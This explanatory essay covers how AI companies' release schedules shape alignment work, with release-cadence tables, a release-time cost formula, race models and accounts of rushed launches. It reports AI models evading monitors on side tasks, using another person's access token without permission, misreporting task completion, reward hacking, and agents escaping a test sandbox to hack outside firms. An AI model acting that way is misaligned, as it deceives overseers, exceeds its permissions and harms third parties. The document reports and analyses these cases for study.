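# How commercial release schedules shape AI alignment research

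## From training run to public release: where alignment work happens

A large language model is a computer program that uses patterns learned from a very large body of writing to produce text and code and to act through other software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable models and sell access to them through chat applications and through an API, which lets other firms' software call the model. AI alignment is the work of making such a system pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers and users intend. Universities, non-profits and government institutes contribute, but much of the work happens inside the companies, on models they are preparing to sell.

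### The life of one model

Work on a model starts with pretraining. A neural network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting model holds a lot of information but has no settled way of behaving. Alignment work at this stage mostly involves choosing data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company combined public web text up to May 2025 with material from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users, then removed duplicates and filtered the rest with classifiers.

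Most alignment training happens next, in post-training, which follows pretraining and shapes how a model behaves. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and engineers train a second model to predict those choices. The main model then produces many answers, the second model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the main model towards answers that score well. In a variant, an AI system makes the comparisons instead. Anthropic used both methods on Opus 4.6.

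Developers also have to write down what good behaviour is, as Anthropic does in its "constitution" and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, none of them on the launch date of a flagship model. The October revision extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. The target of training therefore changes on a separate schedule from flagship launches, and a model reflects the version its trainers used.

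Engineers save copies of a model, called snapshots, as training proceeds, and these can differ a good deal. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with full safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate. The helpful-only snapshots let testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Some snapshots did better on tests related to weapons, others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company took the highest score from any snapshot as its estimate of the model's capabilities. This is a sensible precaution for capabilities, but it is harder to apply to alignment, because a bad behavior in an early snapshot may be gone by release and a new one may have appeared. This matters particularly for outside testers, because the snapshot they test often differs from the released model.

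The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start using the model, usually before anyone outside has access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely, the first such review the company had arranged. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, 42 days before outside partners got the model. Staff reports and automated monitoring from those weeks provided evidence about its alignment. A company can also impose a fixed waiting period after training, during which nobody may use the new model to improve its successors' capabilities.

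The most concentrated safety work on a finished or nearly finished model is the alignment assessment, in which the developer investigates whether the model deceives, cheats, resists oversight or otherwise behaves in ways the developer did not intend. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran automated audits covering thousands of transcripts, reviewed training data, and tested for sabotage and for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked. The overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about the same as for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Two things had got worse: Opus 4.6 was better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing, and it sometimes took risky steps without asking the user when operating a computer. Anthropic judged that neither affected the case for release.

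Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models, add their own findings. Three examined Opus 4.6's alignment: the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, and two private groups, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Their testing window, the time between first access and the date their findings are due, limits what they can try. Internal and external testers also have to account for evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave differently.

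The developer then decides whether to launch the model. Each large developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Under Anthropic's framework, specialist teams wrote a report on Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities, an internal group called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could rule out its ability to automate AI research, so the company relied on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. The survey is weak evidence for such an important decision because it was small and the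 respondents worked for the company about to launch the model.

In a general release, the model goes to the public or to any paying customer. In a limited release, only selected outside partners get it. Mythos Preview launched this way on 7 April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company can also do both at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a single underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse and is for everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations approved by the company. A limited release can also lead into a general one. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* describes a launch to select organisations, with ordinary subscribers to follow within days.

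The developer normally publishes a system card, a document about one model's capabilities, tests and risks, at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, is dated 24 July, the day of the launch. A risk report assesses the risk from all of a developer's current models and comes out at intervals, whether or not there is a release. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reasons behind its increased uncertainty. Some documents appear after launch, such as a separate report on Opus 4.6's capacity for sabotage, which came out on 10 February 2026, five days after the model went on sale.

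Alignment work continues after a model is released to the public. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. That October it updated GPT-5 Instant, with advice from mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. Some fixes are temporary. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the chat application gives the model, and left the fix in training to future releases. Some companies release successive models partly to learn from their use and correct later ones, a practice they call iterative deployment.

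The last stage is retirement. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show Opus 4.1 leaving the API on 5 August 2026, a year to the day after its launch, though researchers can apply for continued access. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after four months, but developers can still use it through the API until April 2027. People outside these companies therefore have limited time to repeat an experiment on a commercial model without special access.

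### Work on one model and research for many

Nearly all the work described so far, from training a model's behaviour to testing it, applies only to that model. Engineers and testers have to repeat much of it for the next model, since a clean result for Opus 4.5 does not establish one for Opus 4.6. The work also has a deadline, because an assessment meant to inform a launch decision is of little use after the decision has been made.

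Other alignment research has no such deadline. Researchers may study why training produces deception, how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, or what a network's internal activity represents. Any answers may apply to models from many companies, but they may also take years to find or turn out to be wrong.

Release teams also use results from longer-term research, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often name, and attribution graphs, which trace how such components contribute to an output. Neither method is specific to one product. Anthropic used both to assess Opus 4.6, together with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It also suppressed the internal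 signals associated with evaluation awareness and repeated some of its behavioural tests, to see whether the model behaved worse when it was less able to recognise that it was being tested. A release team could not have invented all of these methods in the weeks before a launch, but it could use them because other people had already spent a long time developing them.

Release work also feeds back into research. Commercial models give researchers something to study, and an odd result in a pre-release test can start a research project. The two kinds of work overlap, and one person may do both in the same week, but a release date affects them differently. It sets a deadline for release work, whereas it affects research mainly because preparing a release takes up the same people and computers.

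### From GPT-2 to a flagship every two months

Early releases were slower, and for a time this was deliberate. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), but at first published only a much smaller version, citing the danger that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI was more worried about people misusing the model than about the model misbehaving, but the staged release set a precedent for treating the timing of publication as a safety measure.

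OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview. Anyone who signed up could use the model, which had been trained with human feedback, and the company asked users to report problems. OpenAI already had a stronger model, GPT-4. According to the GPT-4 system card, that model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the next seven months or so, until its release on 14 March 2023, testing and adjusting it, with more than 50 outside experts trying to draw out harmful behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo followed 237 days after GPT-4, and GPT-4o 189 days after that.

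The table shows the pace of releases since November 2025. The Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's notes and the OpenAI dates from endoflife.date's *openai api models*, an unofficial list. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the same date for the latest OpenAI release.

| Line | Model | Release date | Days since previous model in the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
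| | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| | Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | first in line |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
| OpenAI flagship | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
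| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The average gap between releases is 60 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 and 62 days from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither series speeds up steadily, and the shortest gap in the table, 29 days, is one of the oldest. The table leaves out the smaller and cheaper models, which need training and testing too. Counting those and the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched models on fourteen separate dates between 24 November 2025 and 9 November 2026, five of them in the last ten weeks.

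These intervals do not measure how long a model takes to produce, because companies work on several models at once. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. A new name also does not always mean an entirely new model. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same underlying model as o3, and OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card for the safety details. A gap of 42 days is therefore not evidence that a company did all the alignment work on a model in that time. But if the same people assess each model, they have another one to assess about every two months in each line.

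Anthropic has reported that, while preparing Opus 4.6, its staff used the model itself, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could use that role to tamper with its own evaluation. The company thought the risk was small, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but that finding depends to some extent on the same tests. It also warned that compressed development timelines may lead teams to accept code changes they do not fully understand. This is one episode at one company, and frequent releases also give developers more chances to find a fault and correct it in the next model.

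## Why companies release when they do

A company that delays a nearly finished model loses sales every day, and some of the customers who buy from a rival in the meantime will stay with that rival. If it launches early, users run into faults that testers would have found, and a fault usually costs more to deal with once millions of people rely on the product.

Makers of ordinary software face the same choice, and in 1980 Okumoto and Goel published a formula for the release date with the lowest total cost. Several of its assumptions fail badly for AI models, but the formula is still useful because it separates quantities that people tend to conflate when they say a company "rushed".

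### The cheapest day to stop testing

Suppose a product contains *a* faults when testing starts, and testers find them at a rate *b* in proportion to the number still hidden. Write m(t) for the number found by day t. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the rule as a differential equation:

dm/dt = b(a − m)

Starting from zero faults found, the solution is:

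m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Early days of testing turn up many faults and later days fewer and fewer. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the costs that go with this curve. Fixing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, after release. Each day of testing costs c3, which can include whatever the company loses by not having launched. If the company releases on day T and the product's life ends on day L, the expected total is:

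C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[m(L) − m(T)] + c3·T

To find the cheapest T, consider one more day of testing. Around day T, testers find about ab·e^(−bT) faults a day, and each one saves the company c2 − c1. The extra day costs c3. Testing is worth continuing until the saving has fallen to the cost:

ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3

Solving for T gives the best release time:

T = (1/b) ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3)

If even the first day of testing saves less than it costs (c3), the cheapest choice is to release without testing (T = 0).

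The numbers in this table are invented. Every row starts with 20 faults.

| Cost of a day's delay (c3) | Extra cost of an escaped fault (c2 − c1) | Detection rate per day (b) | Best testing time | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $10m | 0.05 | 32 days | 4 |
| $4m | $10m | 0.05 | 18 days | 8 |
| $4m | $20m | 0.05 | 32 days | 4 |
| $4m | $10m | 0.10 | 16 days | 4 |
| $10m | $10m | 0.05 | 0 days | 20 |

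When the cost of delay doubles from $2 million to $4 million a day, the testing time that minimises the company's costs falls by two weeks and twice as many faults escape, even though nobody has been careless. As long as some testing is worthwhile, the number of faults that escape is c3/(b(c2 − c1)), which is directly proportional to the cost of delay, c3.

The third and fourth rows show two ways to undo the damage. If lawsuits or angry customers double the cost of an escaped fault, the company goes back to testing for 32 days. If better methods double the rate at which testers find faults, the company gets down to four escapes in 16 days, so better methods can partly substitute for testing time.

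The release date that costs a company the least can still leave it with a very unreliable product. If users run into faults at the same rate as testers did, the product tested for 32 days has about a 4% chance of getting through its first 30 days on sale without a new fault. After 18 days of testing, the chance is about 0.2%.

### Where the formula breaks down for AI

The cost c2 is what the company loses when a fault escapes, which may be much less than the total harm to society. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that AI can harm people who never bought the product, and that some harms are too diffuse for anyone to hold one company liable. A very large harm may also exceed what the company or its insurer can pay, in which case bankruptcy limits the company's loss. A company that counts only its own losses in the formula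 will therefore release too early from society's point of view.

An average cost per fault is also a poor guide when faults differ enormously in severity. Suppose nineteen of the twenty are embarrassing and the other could lead to a catastrophe. The sensible release date then depends almost entirely on whether testers have found the dangerous one, which the curve doesn't show.

According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the underlying model assumes that the chance of finding any given fault stays constant and that repairs are instant and perfect. Neither holds for AI. Evaluation awareness can hide a fault, and more days of the same test will not expose it. If faults were ten times harder to find (b = 0.005 in the first row of the table), the first day of testing would save $1 million but cost $2 million, so the best testing time would drop to zero. That answer is reasonable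 for a company that has only poor tests and only wants to save money, but it is not evidence that the product is safe. Repairs are imperfect too, because engineers often correct a model by training it further, which can change behaviour they didn't mean to change.

The formula also assumes that harm begins on launch day. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The harm occurred during testing, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

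Other AI faults are easy to fix after launch. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew the faulty o4-mini snapshot in less than a week. For faults like that, c2 is barely higher than c1, so early release makes sense. But a company normally picks one release date for both these faults and the dangerous ones, although a limited release lets it partly separate them.

### What competition does to the cost of delay

The formula takes c3 as given, but for an AI company c3 depends heavily on what other companies do. Two well-known models address this directly.

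*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

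The model's prediction is its Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. Against this, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it does win, disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses:

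s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI, each choosing a safety level from 0 to 1. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1. Here μ is how much capability matters to winning relative to skimping on safety, n is the number of teams, and e is the enmity between them. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

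Knowing capabilities raises the risk of disaster in this model. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team always wins, but it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e (the enmity between teams), up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means little safety. With two teams and both e and μ (the importance of capability relative to safety) at 1, the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capability, even its own. Adding teams increases the danger in both cases. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

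This model assumes a single race, after which nothing else matters. Commercial AI has not worked like that so far, since a company that loses a launch in September can win one in November. The model also leaves out the customers, courts and regulators who might punish a reckless winner. Its predictions about the direction of each effect are more useful than its percentages.

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, allow for a race between AI companies that never ends. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are near the front, and that no leader is so entrenched that the others have given up. They mostly treat companies as interested only in profit, though they don't believe this and regard it as a worst case. They also concede that the advantage of being first may be smaller than they assume. Latecomers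 can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait for clearer regulation, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneers.

They conclude that safety can become a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them take care, but each expects to gain by taking less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both take care and 4 if neither does. If only one does, the careful company gets 2 and the careless one gets 12. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does. If lawsuits and lost customers cut the careless company's payoff from 12 to 7, taking care becomes the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to take care.

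Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation easier: more trust, a larger gain when everyone takes care, a smaller loss for a company that takes care alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats, and a larger loss when nobody takes care. Repeated dealings also help because companies can build trust and punish breaches. Askell and colleagues compare AI with pharmaceuticals, where being early to market is also very valuable. They argue that regulation, liability and customers keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety by making safety failures expensive for the company responsible.

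The two papers' views on information are compatible because they concern different facts. In the race model, more knowledge about capability raises the danger. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open about their intentions and how much care they are taking, because that knowledge builds trust. AI companies do nearly the opposite of what both papers imply they should, since they publish benchmark scores when they launch a model but give rivals little way to check how thorough the safety tests were.

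### Launches that moved

The best-documented case of a launch date limiting the time for safety tests is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said safety team members felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in order to meet a date the company's leaders had set. They completed the work in one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

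A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The team had spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and had lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with management that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

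Why the launch had to be in May is less certain, and the newspaper report gives no reason for the date. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI's Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA 'Her'*, remarked at the time that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google's annual conference. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers allege that chief executive Sam Altman had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but moved it to 13 May after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May. They also allege that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported a similar allegation in an earlier suit by the family of Adam Raine.

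The Carrier case concerns a 24-year-old woman who died by suicide in July 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. Her case is limited evidence about the 2024 tests. According to the lawyers' chronology, ChatGPT replied appropriately when she raised suicide in 2024, and its replies got worse after OpenAI updated the model in 2025. Longer testing before the launch could not have covered those later updates.

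Testing also continued after the launch. OpenAI released GPT‑4o to the public in May 2024, and outside testers worked on successive versions from March until late June. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the release. Some of the later testing covered voice features that OpenAI had not yet released, so the gap is less damning than the dates alone make it look.

A rival's influence was easier to see in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in late November, and Altman responded by declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to a report carried by techyes, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward to 11 December because of competition. Some employees reportedly wanted to postpone it for more development (IBTimes UK, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's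 applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Both accounts can be true, because a company can plan a model long before a rival's launch and still change its release date afterwards. Development problems and shortages of server capacity also shift OpenAI's dates, according to the techyes report.

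On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) treats the timing as a sign of their rivalry, although it does not show that either company moved its date. The companies competed largely on price that day. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI set its API price at half the promotional price it was already charging for the previous generation. Anthropic also said it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment testing so far.

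### How close the companies are

By late November 2026 the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, were almost level. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives their best models the same score, 174, on a combined measure of ability. Based on their current rate of sales, he puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's figure, like Anthropic's, counts sales through partners in full, but the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Parekh values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion, and puts their commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and $750 billion.

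Revenue of $81 billion a year is about $220 million a day. If a late flagship cost Anthropic 1% of that, the delay would cost $2.2 million a day, close to the lower figure in the invented example. The real percentage could be much higher or lower, and some sales would be delayed rather than lost.

In the race model, the leader chooses the least safety when the race is nearly tied and scores are public. The commercial evidence is more mixed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while customers' switching costs do not fade in the same way. It puts the share of Anthropic's coding tool among large businesses at 54% and argues that customers have built the tool too deeply into their systems for a better rival model to displace it. If so, a company with loyal customers can launch a few weeks late with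 little risk of losing them. But that loyalty also makes it more valuable to reach uncommitted customers first, so companies still trying to win customers have the most reason to hurry.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking for government help in slowing development, according to Axios. They argued that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single company from slowing down alone. The petition is good evidence of what staff believe, but it does not measure the pressure itself.

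### The argument that safety pays

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can also raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and companies then compete on safety. He accepts in the same essay that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

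Amodei's main example is recruitment. In a follow-up essay, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice there, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so one company could plausibly change another this way. But Amodei is an executive with an obvious interest in this account, and Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

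Mowshowitz's larger objection is that the standard Anthropic sets in its "race to the top" is still far too low. He argues that by staying at the front, the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. The State of AI describes Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later resigned, saying that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing.

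Customers could also reward safety by paying extra for it, but only if they could recognise it, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system. The businesses in Nolan's report were mainly looking harder at what they got for their money. A serious failure is easier to notice. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in autumn 2026, and 梁 (2026) reported in *你放假，AI在进化* that some investment-bank analysts considered this good business, because an incident could have brought customers' claims, regulatory penalties and a lasting loss of trust. The delay was also less expensive because OpenAI had a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ready to sell in the meantime.

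Investors have reasons to favor both caution and speed. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow its releases. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value its shares less for that reason.

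Liability is probably the most direct way to raise the cost of a fault that reaches users. The lawyers in the Carrier case rely on California's strict product liability law, under which a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability strong but think it cannot ensure safety without regulation.

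The prospect of damages may not be enough to make a company delay a launch, partly because a month's delay reduces the current quarter's revenue, while damages can come years later. The Carrier complaint is dated June 2026, more than two years after GPT-4o's launch, and any damages would come later still.

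## Alignment work inside one model's production schedule

Alignment training became a normal part of building a language model because it made a better product. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 often continued an instruction as if it were the opening of a document instead of carrying it out. OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT, described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers, mostly to prompts that customers had submitted. OpenAI trained the model on the examples and then used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

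The contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where the model had to stick to a text it was given, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. But bias hardly improved, and when a user asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

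Training the InstructGPT models took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made them the default for its API customers in January 2022, before the paper came out. Work that needs so little computing power and is so popular with customers is easy to fit into a production schedule. Searching for faults that customers may never notice took longer to become routine. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in a system card in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

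### From target behaviour to release candidate

A company first has to turn its general aims into something it can measure. Anthropic revised its constitution in January 2026, and by the launch of Opus 4.6 on 5 February its tests included two new scores based on that document: whether the model was good for its user and whether it supported the user's autonomy. Companies also set targets based on faults in earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute had found that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, so Anthropic built a test for this, and Opus 4.6 did much better on it.

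Training provides the earliest evidence of how a new model behaves. Reinforcement learning produces a vast number of transcripts of the model's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of them from across Opus 4.6's training. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. The review found cases where the model invented stock prices, claimed to have used tools it had never called, or announced success when only some of the tests had passed. Many of these behaviours were still changing during training, so the review was mainly useful for showing staff what to look for later.

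Anthropic tests snapshots of a model throughout post-training, mainly with an automated behavioural audit. One model, the auditor, receives a short description of a scenario that might bring out bad behaviour. It then plays the user, writes the system prompt, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery, cooperation with misuse and about twenty other traits. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used around 770 scenarios and ran each one three times, for about 2,400 investigations per model. It tested older models on the same set for comparison.

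Average scores from such an audit can be misleading. In Anthropic's example, one model gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time and another always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party, yet both might get a middling score for cooperation with misuse. The audit also misses very rare faults, because it involves only about 100,000 queries, far fewer than a model on public sale receives.

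In one demanding test of the audit, researchers trained models to sabotage Anthropic, and the automated system and a human reviewer together identified them. The reviewer was necessary because the scores alone did not distinguish some of the dangerous models from ones that were merely erratic.

People can read only a small share of what these tools produce. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated "tens or hundreds of thousands" of evaluation transcripts, and experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" by hand. If Anthropic generated 100,000 transcripts and experts inspected 1,000, they read one in a hundred. The assessment took "many hundreds" of expert hours. Eight hundred hours, for example, would be a week's work for twenty people. Anthropic published the same ranges for Opus 4.6, except that its assessment took "hundreds" of expert hours.

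Automated tools can also follow up their own findings. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched twenty automated auditors at once, collected their findings in a file, used a model to generate twenty new lines of inquiry, and repeated the cycle about fifty times. In these audits, Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for instructions on making illegal drugs but sometimes complied if the request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question.

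Invented scenarios can miss what happens in ordinary work, so Anthropic also studied real use. Staff tried several snapshots and submitted hundreds of observations, and a monitor based on Opus 4.5 checked about a tenth of the model's actions in the company's coding tool. In one case, Opus 4.6 lacked permission to submit some code, so it searched an internal system, found an access token that it identified as someone else's, and used it without being told to.

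In the week of 26 January, less than two weeks before launch, Anthropic also compared Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on conversations with outside users who had agreed to share their data. Opus 4.6 more often misreported whether it had finished a task. But when researchers reran problem conversations from older models, Opus 4.6 misreported this less often. Anthropic published both results and said it had not fully validated the method. The launch date left little time to find out which result was right.

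When testers find a fault in a snapshot, engineers can change the training data or the rewards and produce a new snapshot. Anthropic did this several times for Mythos Preview after staff saw early versions take reckless actions. Such changes could improve a model's test scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere. To limit that risk, Anthropic kept the prompts, software and detailed scenarios in its assessments separate from those it used in training.

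Each training change also makes earlier test results slightly out of date. Testers can rerun automated tests on the release candidate, but they may have to run slower tests on an older snapshot. Anthropic assessed biological weapons risk through expert testing and trials with human participants, which took too long to run on the final Mythos Preview, so it used an earlier version. It then compared the two versions' scores on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous capabilities were similar. This inference is reasonable for knowledge of biology but would be weaker for alignment.

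The evidence then goes to the people who decide. Under the version of its safety framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, they focus less on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on how it changes the overall risk described in the latest risk report. This can save a lot of work. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that alignment risk was unchanged from its assessment of Mythos Preview, which had come out nine days earlier. That assessment rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. Reusing an assessment makes some sense when the newer model is less capable, although a less capable model can still be worse aligned.

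### When a fault turns up late

Retraining is the most thorough way to fix a fault found late, and the hardest to fit in before a launch. Engineers have to find the cause, change the training, produce a new snapshot and repeat the tests, and the change may make the model worse at something customers pay for. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Anthropic found that a block of training meant to teach Opus 4.7 business skills and resistance to hostile agents had also made it less honest, and left that block out of Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest, but it finished a simulation of running a vending-machine business with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and was also easier for simulated scammers to fool.

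Opus 4.8 came out 42 days after Opus 4.7. When the next model is due that soon, a company has less reason to delay the current one to retrain away a flaw. Users get the fix fairly soon, but they use the flawed model until then.

A safeguard outside the model is much quicker to add. For example, a system prompt change dealt with most of Mythos 5's problem in conversations about suicide, and Anthropic handled some child safety weaknesses the same way. But businesses that use a model through the API do not get the chat application's system prompt, so they have to supply such protections themselves.

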